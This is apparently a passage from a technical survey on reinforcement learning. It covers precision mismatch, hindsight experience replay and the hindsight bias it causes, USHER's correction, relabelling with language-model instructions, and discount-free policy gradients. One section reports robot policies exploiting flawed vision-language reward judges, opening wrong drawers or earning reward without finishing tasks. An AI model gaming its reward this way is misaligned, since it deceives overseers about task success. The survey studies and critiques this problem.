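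A feedback loop could explain both results. Precision determines how large the mismatch is for given parameters, and biased or noisy updates can move the parameters to where the mismatch is larger, which makes the next updates worse. Qi and colleagues also saw the mismatch grow before each collapse, and they suspect that some bias in the optimisation drives this growth. If so, reducing either the rounding error or the step size could break the loop, but neither is certain to be enough.

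The results on mixture-of-experts models are inconclusive. Qi and colleagues found that FP16 improved training on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with three algorithms, all of which used importance weights. Yu and colleagues used FP16 without such weights and gained at most 0.3 points over uncorrected BF16. Their runs were short, and the uncorrected BF16 runs did not collapse, so they show little about whether FP16 prevents collapse in longer training.

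## Hindsight experience replay: relabelling failed attempts with the goal they reached

Relabelling keeps the states and actions of an attempt and changes the goal attached to them. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) illustrate the idea with a row of n bits. Each episode has a random starting row and a random target row, every action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 per step until the row matches the target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an untrained agent will almost never receive any other reward.

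A standard deep Q-learning agent solved the task only up to 13 bits. When it also learned from attempts relabelled with the row of bits they ended on as the goal, it solved the task up to 50 bits.

### The algorithm

In hindsight experience replay (HER), the policy and the Q-function take the goal as an extra input, so that one network covers all goals. The designer supplies a reward function that works for any goal, and a rule that finds a goal which a given state satisfies. If a robot has to push a box to a target position, for example, the rule just reads off the current position of the box. Training repeats these steps:

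1. Draw a starting state and a goal g, and let the agent pursue g until the episode ends.
2. Store every step in a memory, with its state, action, next state, goal g and reward.
3. For every step, choose k additional goals. In the most successful version, these are goals that the agent reached later in the same episode.
4. Recompute the reward of the step for each additional goal, and store a copy with the new goal and reward.
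5. Draw random samples from the memory and update the Q-function with an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from another policy's actions.

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested HER on a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. The base algorithm was DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions. DDPG solved none of the tasks without HER and all three almost perfectly with it. The best values of k were 4 and 8. With larger values, too little of the data concerned the original goals. HER also helped when every episode had the same goal.

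"Hindsight Experience Replay" also tested rewards based on the distance to the target, and the arm learned none of the tasks, with or without HER. This result doesn't count against potential-based shaping, because the distance rewards replaced the binary reward instead of adding to it.

HER is still widely used. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "ubiquitous" relabelling method for tasks with a binary reward at the end. *SUN* (2026), a method for finding novel states, uses it because early attempts almost never reach their goals, so the memory would otherwise contain almost only failures. The goal can also be a sentence, as in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which relabels a robot's failed attempts with tasks the robot did accomplish.

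### Why recomputing the reward seems harmless

Andrychowicz and colleagues justify relabelling by noting that the goal affects the agent's actions but not the environment's dynamics. If a push moved the box three centimetres to the left, it would have done so whatever goal the agent had.

The agent did choose its actions for a different goal, which would often call for importance weights. One-step Q-learning doesn't need them. It moves Q(s, a, g) towards

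r + γ max Q(s′, a′, g).

The value of an action doesn't depend on how often the agent chooses it, so the update only needs a fair sample of the next states s′ that follow s and a. (Updates that add up rewards over several steps lose this protection, because the agent chose the later actions for the old goal. *Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addresses that separate problem.)

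HER draws the additional goals from the states that the agent went on to reach. These depend on s′, so the next states may not be a fair sample for every goal. They would be if the designer drew the additional goals at random.

### The deterministic case

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that this dependence does no harm in deterministic environments, where the state and action determine the next state. They assume that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, and that the exploring agent takes every action with nonzero probability. The average HER update is then an exact gradient step towards the Bellman target, with errors weighted by how often each combination of state, action and goal appears in the relabelled data. The optimal Q-function is a fixed point of this update, and the only one if there are finitely many states.

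Given s and a, there is only one possible s′, so the goal gives no further information about it. Relabelling therefore changes how often the learner sees each combination of state, action and goal, but not what follows from it. An agent with the correct Q-function for every goal acts optimally for every goal, so HER preserves the optimal policies whatever mix of goals the designer started with. The mix can still matter if the network is too small to fit all goals at once, because training on relabelled data favours accuracy on the goals the agent happens to reach.

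The bit-flipping task meets all the conditions, but the sliding task violates the reachability condition because the robot cannot fetch the puck once it is out of reach. This violation is probably minor, since the proof uses reachability only to ensure that every combination appears in the data, and relies on determinism to remove the bias.

### Hindsight bias

Blier and Ollivier's other theorem concerns any finite environment with an added action that sends the agent to a state chosen uniformly at random and freezes it there forever. Suppose the learner keeps a separate value for each combination of state, action and goal, and the exploring agent tries every action and visits every state under every goal. Then any fixed point of HER overestimates the value of the added action, for every goal and from every state where the agent is not yet frozen.

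The error can be large. Suppose there are 100 states, the agent earns 1 for every step it spends at the goal, γ is 0.9, and the learner relabels 80 per cent of its samples, the share in Blier and Ollivier's experiments. The true chance that a jump lands on a given goal is 1 in 100. But when the learner relabels a jump with a state that came after it, the new goal is always the place where the agent landed. If the original goals are uniform and the agent jumps equally often under each, the apparent success rate is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 80 per cent. For a start away from the goal, the learner therefore values the jump at 7.2 instead of 0.09.

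The theorem is about the jump's value and doesn't by itself show that the agent will choose to jump. With these numbers, though, an agent that can walk reliably and stay at the goal would walk to goals up to three steps away and jump for more distant ones. In Blier and Ollivier's experiment, the agent moved with some noise through a four-dimensional space that wraps around at its edges. Once they added the jump, HER no longer learned the task, but Q-learning without relabelling learned it.

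The error arises because the learner chooses the goal after seeing the outcome, so the goal carries information about luck. If the learner relabels an attempt to cross a slippery floor with the far side as its goal, it has selected an attempt in which the robot did not slip, because attempts in which the robot slipped get other goals. Researchers call this error *hindsight bias*, after the psychological term for people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know that it happened.

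Changing the goal before the attempt avoids this selection. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), a method for training language models on hard problems, changes the prompt to make success more likely, then uses importance weights to correct the gradient for the change from the original prompt.

### A worked example

*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the bias on a grid where a robot can take a long, safe route to its goal or a shorter one through a danger zone, which has a 75 per cent chance of stopping it. A reduced version with the same settings is small enough to solve by hand.

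Suppose every episode has the same goal, and reaching it earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A risky step reaches the goal with probability 0.25 and otherwise leaves the robot stuck. A safe path always reaches it in three steps. With a discount factor of 0.825, the safe path is worth 0.825² = 0.68 and the risky step is worth 0.25.

The learner uses eight relabelled samples for every original one. Out of four risky attempts, one succeeds on average:

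- The successful attempt yields nine samples. All nine have the commanded goal as their label, because that is also the state the robot reached.
- The three failed attempts yield 27 samples. The three originals keep the commanded goal, and the other 24 get the place where the robot is stuck.

Nine of the 12 samples labelled with the commanded goal are successes, so the learner values the risky step at 0.75 and prefers it to the safe path. More data would make this estimate more precise but would not correct its error.

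In this setting, relabelling multiplies the odds of success by k + 1, where k is the number of relabelled samples per original. The choice of k can therefore determine which route the robot takes.

| Relabelled samples per original | Apparent value of the risky step | Preferred route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | Safe |
| 1 | 0.40 | Safe |
| 4 | 0.63 | Safe |
| 8 | 0.75 | Risky |

The same rule makes rare failures look even rarer. With k = 8, an action that fails 5 per cent of the time appears to fail 0.6 per cent of the time.

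In the full grid, HER learned the short, dangerous route and reached the goal less often than ordinary Q-learning, which learned the safe one.

### USHER: weighting the luck back out

Schramm and colleagues correct the bias by applying importance weights to the environment's outcomes, instead of to the policy's actions as the methods in earlier sections did.

Let f(g|s, a) be the probability that a sample of action a in state s ends up with the label g, and let f(g|s′) be that probability once the next state is known. By Bayes' rule, the next states in the samples labelled g have the distribution

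f(s′|s, a, g) = f(s′|s, a) × f(g|s′) / f(g|s, a).

The last fraction is the bias ratio. In the example, 12 of the 36 samples have the commanded goal as their label, so f(g|s, a) is 1/3. After a success, f(g|s′) is 1, and after a failure it is 1/9. The ratios are 3 and 1/3, which turn the true probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 into 0.75 and 0.25. (In the full formula, both probabilities also depend on the goal the agent was pursuing and the number of steps left. USHER gives the Q-function this pursued goal as a separate input from the goal that determines the reward.)

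Dividing by the ratio would remove the bias, provided that f(g|s′) is never zero. If the learner discarded the original samples, no failed attempt would have the commanded goal as its label, and no weight could bring the failures back. USHER therefore mixes in goals drawn uniformly from all possible goals, without regard to the outcome. If a share α of the samples for g are of this kind, s′ appears among them with probability

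α f(s′|s, a) + (1 − α) f(s′|s, a) × f(g|s′) / f(g|s, a).

Dividing the true probability f(s′|s, a) by this expression gives the weight

W = f(g|s, a) / [α f(g|s, a) + (1 − α) f(g|s′)].

With α = 0.5, successes make up half the samples in the example and get a weight of 0.5, while failures get a weight of 1.5. The weighted shares are 0.25 and 0.75, which are the correct values. W also cannot exceed 1/α, which limits the variance.

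Because f is unknown, USHER trains a second output of the Q-network to predict it. With T steps left, the relabelling rule picks the next state with probability 1/T and a later state otherwise. The prediction for one step can therefore build on the prediction for the next, as with a value function.

The identity for W is correct, but the algorithm doesn't quite match it. The identity holds only if a share α of the samples *for each goal* is independent of the outcome, whereas the algorithm draws a share α of *all* goals uniformly. The two agree only for goals that both sampling methods pick equally often. With 30 possible goals in the example and α = 0.5, the estimate converges to 0.44 instead of 0.25. With α = 0.01, the value in the paper's main text, it converges to 0.254, so the error is small here. Replacing α f(g|s, a) in the denominator with α times the uniform probability of g would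 remove the error.

### What the correction achieves

Schramm and colleagues compared USHER with HER on several tasks that involve chance.

| Task | Success with HER | Success with USHER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Throwing a ball at a target, with a 50% chance of wind | 55% | 75% |
| Simulated navigation with a shortcut that may be blocked | About 50% | Near 100% |
| The same navigation on a physical robot | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

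In the navigation task, the robot trained with HER drove into the obstacle repeatedly, while the one trained with USHER hit it once and then went around it. The physical robot replayed action sequences recorded in simulation, so it could not react to its own errors. A difference of two successes in ten trials could easily be due to chance, and the simulated results are stronger evidence.

On the throwing task, USHER learned as fast as HER until bias began to hurt HER's performance. USHER also matched HER on deterministic robot-arm tasks, where HER has no bias to correct. The correction therefore did not noticeably slow learning.

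The throwing task violates an assumption of the proof. The wind stays the same throughout an episode, but the robot doesn't observe it, so the next state depends on more than the observed state and action. USHER underestimated its rewards on this task but still outperformed HER.

USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per batch. This mattered little in these experiments because simulating the robots and running their policies took most of the time.

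A more important qualification is that Schramm and colleagues clip the weights for the Q-function to between 1/(1 + c) and 1 + c. Performance was best with c at about 0.3, which limits the weights to between 0.77 and 1.3. They say clipping accepts some hindsight bias to reduce variance, and report that the bias is negligible in most environments when c is above 1.

Clipping can reintroduce substantial bias, as the worked example shows. With α = 0.01, the exact weights are 0.34 for a success and 2.94 for a failure. Clipping with c = 0.3 raises the estimated value of the risky step from about 0.25 to 0.64, just below the safe path's 0.68. Even with c = 1, the estimate is 0.43. The best-performing version of USHER therefore only partly corrects the bias, and its results are not evidence for the unbiased version.

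A partial correction may work better when goals are continuous, such as positions on a table. Schramm and colleagues prove that, in this case, HER with separate inputs for the two goals has the correct values whenever the two goals coincide. This is because a relabelled goal almost never equals the commanded goal exactly, so only original samples determine the values for the commanded goal. But a neural network generalises from nearby goals. Relabelling helps with the commanded goal only because of this generalisation, which can also spread the bias.

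### Two disputed explanations of the bias

In an earlier paper, *ARCHER*, Lanka and Wu (2018) attribute the bias to the agent's actions. They argue that the policy would probably have chosen a different action if it had been given the new goal, so relabelled data overstate the probability of the action it took. To correct this, they give relabelled samples larger rewards than original samples, which means smaller penalties when rewards are negative. This made learning more efficient on two simulated robot-arm tasks.

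The explanation doesn't fit Q-learning, which estimates an action's value, not the probability that the agent takes it. The remedy also moves the estimate in the wrong direction when outcomes are partly random. In the worked example, doubling the rewards of relabelled samples raises the estimated value of the risky step from 0.75 to 1.42, more than any policy can earn. Even in a deterministic environment, the same step now has different rewards depending on whether the sample was relabelled, so Blier and Ollivier's guarantee no longer applies. Faster learning on two tasks doesn't show that the method corrects the bias.

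*Addressing Hindsight Bias in Multigoal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes bias-corrected HER (BHER), which also uses importance weights. It reports better results than several other methods on robotics tasks. Schramm and colleagues believe that its derivation is wrong, because the proof assumes that the next state is independent of the goal once the state and action are known:

f(s′|s, a, g) = f(s′|s, a).

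This holds for goals chosen in advance, but not for goals chosen based on what happened next. For a success in the worked example, the left-hand side is 0.75 and the right-hand side is 0.25. If the proof does rest on this assumption, it assumes that the bias it is meant to correct is absent. Good results on robots would not settle the dispute, because a deterministic simulator has no such bias to remove.

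### Learning without choosing goals by outcome

Blier and Ollivier avoid HER's bias by drawing goals independently of the outcome. With 1,000 possible goals, however, the learner would get a reward in only about one sample in 1,000. Their δ-methods calculate the average effect of this rare reward instead of waiting for it to occur in a sample.

Let φ(s) be the goal that state s achieves, and η the learning rate. In the version with a separate value for every combination, each step changes two entries:

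q(s, a, φ(s)) ← q(s, a, φ(s)) + η

q(s, a, g) ← q(s, a, g) + η[γ max q(s′, a′, g) − q(s, a, g)],

where g is a goal drawn independently. The first line adds the reward for the goal that the agent has already reached before it acts, so it contains no information about the luck that follows. The second line passes value back from the next state. With uniform goals, q is the ordinary Q-value multiplied by the number of goals, which doesn't affect the ranking of actions.

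These updates are unbiased even when outcomes are random, and Blier and Ollivier extend them to continuous spaces and to methods that train a policy directly. The deep Q-learning version, δ-DQN, learned the task with the jump action, which HER could not learn. But HER was the most efficient method on the tasks it could learn. The δ-methods failed when the wrap-around space had more than 15 dimensions, and they learned nothing on a simulated box-pushing task that HER solves easily.

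Blier and Ollivier suggest two reasons. The second line still uses random goals, so information about a goal spreads slowly to distant states. With continuous goals, the network must also produce very large values near the goal and small ones elsewhere. Schramm and colleagues observed a related instability in their experiments, in which values at the reached goals kept growing until a random goal fell nearby and brought them down.

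Another way to avoid selecting goals by outcome is to update the values for every goal after every step. A learner that did this in the worked example would count all the failures against the commanded goal and value the risky step at 0.25. Copying each sample for every goal is usually too slow, so Matthews and colleagues built a network that outputs the values for all goals at once. With 512 goals, it ran 264 times as fast as copying, and training was only 34 per cent slower than with a single goal.

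They aimed to extract more information from each attempt rather than to remove hindsight bias, and their experiments don't separate the two effects. In a survival game with 512 goals, their method outperformed HER overall but often did worse than the baselines on easy goals. In a simpler version with 136 goals, HER did better. Their method also requires a fairly small, finite set of goals, although a fine grid can approximate positions in a low-dimensional space.

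## Relabelling with instructions written by a language model

Hindsight experience replay needs a rule that finds a goal for any state and a reward function that works for any goal. Designers have neither when goals are sentences. A robot told to put a green container in a bowl might put a roll of tape there instead. That attempt satisfies "put the tape in the bowl", "pick up the tape" and many other instructions, but most states along the way match nothing a person would ask for. *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022) gives this as the reason the usual mapping from states to goals doesn't work for language.

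Designers use a language model to write a new instruction that fits what the agent did in the failed attempt. They have no reward function for the new instruction, so they usually also use a model to judge whether the attempt satisfies it.

### The exact method for known goals

One-step Q-learning can reuse an attempt for a new goal without importance weights for the actions. A policy gradient needs those weights because it depends on how the policy would act if it were pursuing the new goal. In *Hindsight policy gradients*, Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017) derived the exact correction.

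Let g be the commanded goal, h an alternative goal, and p(h) the probability that the original task distribution asks for h. An attempt made under g contributes

Σ_h p(h) Σ_t ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ, h) Σ_{u>t} w_u r(s_u, h),

where w_u is the product of π(a_k|s_k, h)/π(a_k|s_k, g) over all steps k before u. The average contribution is the exact gradient of the original objective. The sum runs over every goal instead of one picked after the outcome, so there is no hindsight bias. The computation stays manageable because goals that the attempt did not reach usually have zero reward and drop out.

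The formula requires the reward for every combination of state and goal, and the original goal probabilities p(h). Even with both, Rauber and colleagues found that learning was unstable with the unbiased version, probably because of its variance. So they normalised the weights across the batch, which introduced some bias. With this and a few other shortcuts, their agents needed far fewer attempts to learn than agents trained with ordinary policy gradients.

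### Learning from Hindsight on robots

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* trains vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. It builds on GRPO and, in simulation, samples eight attempts per instruction. If all eight fail, they score the same and the policy learns nothing from them. The method, LfH, relabels groups whose average reward is below 0.8:

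1. It picks one failed attempt at random and shows the video to a vision-language model, along with the original instruction and a list of the objects in the scene. The model answers "Nothing" if the gripper touched no object. Otherwise it describes what the robot did as an instruction of under 20 words.
2. In separate queries, the model judges whether each of the eight attempts completed the new instruction. "Yes" earns 1, "no" earns 0 and "unsure" earns 0.5.
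3. LfH computes advantages from these rewards and adds a second term to the training objective.

All eight attempts receive the same new instruction because GRPO compares their rewards. This also limits hindsight bias, since the other seven attempts can count as failures.

The reward of 0.5 is meant to stop the algorithm from treating a doubtful attempt as a clear success or failure. But GRPO compares each reward with the others in its group. In a group with one "yes", one "unsure" and six "no" answers, the advantages are about 2.3, 0.9 and −0.5, so LfH still reinforces the doubtful attempt.

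The combined objective is

L = L_GRPO + λ min(L_hindsight, c).

The team chose λ to make the two terms similar in size, and set c near the 85th percentile of early values of the hindsight term. The cap applies to the term's value rather than its gradient, so above c the term is constant and contributes nothing to the update.

### Why LfH drops the exact weights

The robot produced its actions while following g, so the hindsight term needs importance weights. The team first tried multiplying the ratios for the current step and all earlier ones. The median product was 1.9 × 10⁻¹², and 16.6 per cent of the products were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. The largest tenth of the products made up 68.7 per cent of the total weight. Both this version and one with normalised weights did worse than GRPO without relabelling.

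LfH therefore uses only the ratio for the current step,

π(aₜ|oₜ, h)/π_old(aₜ|oₜ, g),

where oₜ is what the robot observes. The median of this ratio is 0.94, and the team argues that the bias is small when the two instructions lead to similar actions. Like the OffPAC shortcut, the ratio corrects the choice of action but not the situations in which the robot has to choose. A median near 1 is little reassurance about those situations, because even a constant ratio of 0.94 would shrink to 1.9 × 10⁻¹² in about 440 steps.

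Later actions cause another error. The product up to the current step is exact only when multiplied by the action's true advantage under the new instruction. LfH multiplies it by a score for the whole attempt, which also depends on later actions that the robot chose under the old instruction.

### What LfH achieves

The team tested LfH on LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, using instructions that differed from those in the robot's demonstrations. LfH reached GRPO's final performance in 6 training steps instead of about 30, so it needed about a fifth as many attempts. It used 70 to 80 per cent of the groups of attempts, while GRPO discarded most of them.

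A physical Franka arm was trained to put a green container in a bowl. After 160 training attempts, success had risen from 0 to 56 per cent with LfH and to 22 per cent with GRPO. Each method had only one training run, so the simulated results, which average four runs, are stronger evidence. The savings are also in robot time only, and relabelling took about 155 seconds per training step on eight H100 GPUs in the simulated experiments.

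The content of the labels matters. On the simulated task "close the microwave", LfH eventually reached a 94 per cent success rate, while GRPO never succeeded. Shuffling the new instructions between groups but keeping the rewards and advantages reduced LfH's success rate to 0. Neither random rewards nor paraphrasing the original instruction helped much.

The team does not report how often the labels were correct. Removing the object list, the "Nothing" option or the "unsure" option slowed learning, which suggests that label errors impair learning. In one published example, the robot was supposed to put a wine bottle in a bowl, and the model's new instruction was to pour the bottle's contents into the bowl.

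### AgentHER: two models check each new goal

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, relabels failed attempts by language agents that browse websites or call software tools. The procedure has four stages:

1. A classifier discards attempts that contain serious reasoning errors or nothing useful.
2. A summariser lists what the agent actually found or did.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes a request that the attempt would satisfy and gives a confidence score. A different model, Qwen2.5-72B, checks the request against the full record. Both scores must reach a threshold, for which 0.5 worked best, and GPT-4o-mini gets up to three tries.
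4. The program turns accepted pairs into training examples, which another model learns to imitate.

The two-model rule has an exception. If all three tries fail, the program can accept a request with a score of only 0.8 times the threshold. In Ding's pseudocode, Qwen never checked these requests.

Ding collected 3,000 failures on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, and the filter accepted 2,144 of them when paired with new goals. Three annotators judged a sample of 137 accepted pairs and found 133 (97.1 per cent) valid. With only four errors in the sample, the true error rate could plausibly be between 1 and 7 per cent. On ToolBench, which tests tool use, 96.0 per cent were valid. The filter also discards good data, since 38.7 per cent of the rejected WebArena pairs were valid.

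The table shows how the checks affected Qwen2.5-7B on 200 WebArena tasks that Ding had kept out of training.

| Training data | Invalid goals (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals checked by two different models | 2.9 | 26.5 |
| Same model used twice | 4.4 | 26.0 |
| One model only | 5.9 | 25.7 |
| No confidence threshold | 15.0 | 22.3 |
| Random goals | Not measured | 20.4 |
| Successful attempts only | No relabelling | 17.8 |

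Training with random goals scored 2.6 points higher than training on successful attempts alone, so part of the 8.7-point gain doesn't depend on matching goals to attempts.

One of Ding's examples shows how an error can pass both checks. On GitLab, a site for software projects, a user wanted a list of their open issues that had not changed in the last 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered for recent changes, got 8, and answered that there were 8 open issues and none was stale. The new goal was to list *all* the user's open issues with their labels and dates. Both models accepted this goal, with scores of 0.86 and 0.91, although the final answer covers only 8 of the 11 issues. The other three appear to be the stale issues that the user wanted.

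Ding also proves that, with a perfect judge, every accepted pair is one that an ideal policy could produce, and calls this result "unbiasedness". It is weaker than an unbiased update, which would also require each pair to have the correct weight in the average.

Other tests of language-model judges give much lower figures. For *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts labelled 1,302 web-agent attempts. None of the 12 language-model judges tested exceeded 70 per cent precision, so at least three in ten of the attempts that each judge passed were failures. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports results for newer judges on 292 of these attempts. The models that write out their judgements had 77 to 89 per cent precision but recognised only 35 to 65 per cent of the successes.

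These figures are compatible with Ding's, because the judges in those tests assessed goals set in advance, whereas AgentHER writes each goal to fit what happened. LfH does both, writing an instruction to fit one attempt and then judging seven other attempts against it.

### ECHO: testing the new goal by acting on it

Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, let the language model rewrite the actions as well as the goal. Their system, ECHO, stores the resulting plans in the agent's memory without changing the model's weights. In one example, an agent in a grid world failed to pick up a grey key but had seen a grey star on the way. ECHO wrote a plan for picking up the star, which the agent had never done.

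To check such plans, Hu and colleagues gave 40 of them to the agent. It reached the new goal 34 times (85 per cent). It failed four times because it departed from the plan and twice because the plan contained impossible steps.

Running the agent again tests whether success is repeatable, which a judge can't establish by reading an old record. In *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a new task for a failed attempt, then run the agent on that task. Roughly half of the failures become successes. The new run also avoids hindsight bias, provided the system counts the runs that fail again. However, it requires another attempt, which relabelling was supposed to avoid.

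### Actions chosen for another instruction

Relabelling can redefine success by changing the action probabilities, the mix of goals, or the standard for judging an attempt. Importance weights can correct for the change in action probabilities, as in hindsight policy gradients, but the exact weights are useless in practice for long attempts. LfH's one-step ratio partly corrects for this change.

AgentHER does not try to make this repair and trains models to imitate GPT-3.5's attempts, including any steps that served only the old goal. In the GitLab example, a model that learns to list all open issues also learns to filter out old issues.

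### A different mix of goals

In principle, importance weights can also correct the mix of goals, as long as the data include every goal that users might ask for. If instruction h makes up a share q(h) of the relabelled data and a share p(h) of users' requests, its weight should be p(h)/q(h). When instructions are sentences, designers rarely know either share.

A more basic obstacle for LfH is that the correct weight is often zero. On the physical arm, the original objective contained a single instruction, about the green container. "Pick up the tape" has p(h) = 0, so exact weights would delete it and leave only the original training signal. LfH can help only because it ignores this correction. It maximises the original objective plus success on tasks outside that objective, because the skills may transfer.

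This addition would not change the best behaviour for the original instruction if the network could respond to each instruction independently. But the extra tasks help only because the network shares parameters between instructions, and this sharing means they can also interfere with the original task. To reduce this risk, LfH stops relabelling a group once its average reward reaches 0.8. In the microwave experiment, by the time the robot reliably closed the door, it had also stopped going for a nearby mug.

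Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Planner*, claim that a policy trained on the relabelled mix q always does worse on the original mix p than the best policy for p. This claim is too strong, because a policy that can treat every goal separately may be optimal under both. It is more plausible with limited data, the case they emphasise. To avoid the problem, they keep the original instruction and have a language model append the actions that would have completed it. This preserves the mix of goals, but nobody has tested whether the appended actions work.

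A shift can also leave out the goals that matter most. *Hindsight Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2019) describes a robot arm that has to lift objects into the air. An untrained arm rarely lifts anything, so nearly all the relabelled goals lie on the table. The method therefore gives priority to relabelled goals close to the original ones.

AgentHER tends to make goals easier by dropping the requirements that the agent failed to meet. A request for a Michelin-starred restaurant with a vegan menu, open after 9 pm on Sundays, became a request for the best-rated restaurant with a vegan menu. Ding shows that the relabelled goals cover 14 of 18 task types, while the successful attempts cover 11. This is evidence of variety, but it doesn't establish that the mix is closer to what users want.

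In *State2State*, Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let an agent act at random in text-based environments, then train a language model to reproduce the observations the agent reached. A program, rather than a model, judges success by checking for an exact match. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, this training alone lowered Qwen3-4B's success on the human-written tasks from 23.6 to 21.0 per cent. Further training on the human-written tasks raised it to 55.5 per cent, compared with 49.6 per cent without the first stage, although the first stage also used additional computation.

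### A different standard of success

Importance weights cannot repair a wrong judgement, because they change how much an attempt counts and not whether it counts as a success.

Some of a judge's errors don't change how policies rank. Suppose the judge passes true successes with probability a and failures with a smaller probability b, whatever else the agent did. The judged success rate is then b + (a − b) × the true rate, so it ranks all policies correctly.

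The ranking of policies can change when the judge passes some kinds of failure more often than others. Suppose it passes 90 per cent of successes, 80 per cent of attempts with the wrong object and 10 per cent of attempts in which the robot does nothing. A policy that succeeds 60 per cent of the time and otherwise does nothing scores 0.58, while one that succeeds 40 per cent of the time and otherwise uses the wrong object scores 0.84.

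Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, observed this kind of error in training. They used different rewards to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several. One reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates success from camera images.

| Reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator's own completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |
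| Robometer with other objects edited back into place | +14.1 | +1.9 |

A physical robot arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials before training with Robometer and 24.2 per cent after. The usual accuracy check had not revealed this problem. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54 per cent of the time. Luo and colleagues fixed the problem by re-rendering each video, before Robometer scored it, with the objects that the instruction did not name in their original positions.

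The damage can be worse when the judge is the only source of reward. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot policy that collected high rewards from a vision-language model without ever completing its task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that this is the main way general-purpose models fail as judges.

LfH is less exposed because the simulator or a human still rewards the original task. LfH also discards the model's judgement and restores the original reward if the new instruction has the same wording as the original. But this check ignores only differences in capitals and punctuation. If the model mistook the tape for the container and wrote "put the container in the bowl", the instruction would count as new because it lacks the word "green". LfH would then reward the robot for confusing the two objects, which the training was meant to correct.

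## Policy gradients that drop the discount factor

Relabelling changes the goals attached to the data. The next learning aid leaves the data, goals and rewards alone and drops a factor from the update rule. When the objective is the expected discounted return, the policy gradient theorem gives its gradient as

∇J = E[Σₜ γᵗ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) Q(sₜ, aₜ)].

The discount factor appears in two places. Inside Q, it shrinks rewards that arrive long after the action. The outer weight γᵗ shrinks the influence of decisions late in an episode, because the objective hardly counts the rewards they affect. Most implementations keep the discount in Q but omit the outer weight, so their average update is

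F = E[Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) Q(sₜ, aₜ)].

With γ = 0.99, the outer weight at step 500 would be 0.007, so the agent would learn almost nothing from the second half of a 1,000-step episode. Designers rarely want that. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* that designers usually judge an agent by its undiscounted return. The gradient of that return has no outer weight, but it also uses an undiscounted Q, so F matches neither this gradient nor the gradient of the discounted return.

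The problem disappears when γ = 1. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, note that recent work on language models uses this setting, so dropping the discount factor matters mainly for tasks such as games and robot control.

### The symmetry test

In 2014, Thomas left open whether F might be the exact gradient of some other objective. Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that it need not be the gradient of any function. (They corrected some of the mathematical statements in October 2026 but kept the main result and the counterexamples.)

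They first rewrite the update as

F = Σ_s d(s) ∇V(s), with d(s) = P(s₀ = s) + (1 − γ) Σ_{t≥1} P(sₜ = s).

Adding up the weights on the decision at step i confirms this. The gradient of the value at an earlier step t includes that decision with weight γⁱ⁻ᵗ, so the total is γⁱ + (1 − γ)(γⁱ⁻¹ + … + γ + 1) = γⁱ + (1 − γⁱ) = 1, as in F.

The weights d(s) depend on the policy, but F contains no term for how they change. F raises the values of the states that the policy visits without accounting for how the policy affects which states it visits.

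The test relies on the fact that the order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth function of two parameters. If F₁ and F₂ are the slopes of one such function in the directions θ₁ and θ₂, then ∂F₁/∂θ₂ must equal ∂F₂/∂θ₁.

Nota and Thomas apply this to an environment with two states. In the first state, action a₁ leads to the second state and a₂ ends the episode. In the second state, a₁ earns a reward of 1, a₂ earns 0, and the episode ends either way. The agent chooses a₁ with probability σ(θ₁) in the first state and σ(θ₂) in the second, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and σ′ is its derivative.

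| Update | Component for θ₁ | Component for θ₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discounted gradient | γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂) | γσ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) |
| Undiscounted gradient | σ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂) | σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) |
| F, without the outer weight | γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂) | σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) |

F takes its first component from the discounted gradient and its second from the undiscounted one. Differentiating the first by θ₂ gives γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), and differentiating the second by θ₁ gives σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂). The gap is

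(1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂),

which is positive at every parameter setting whenever γ is below 1. F is therefore not a gradient here, even in a small region.

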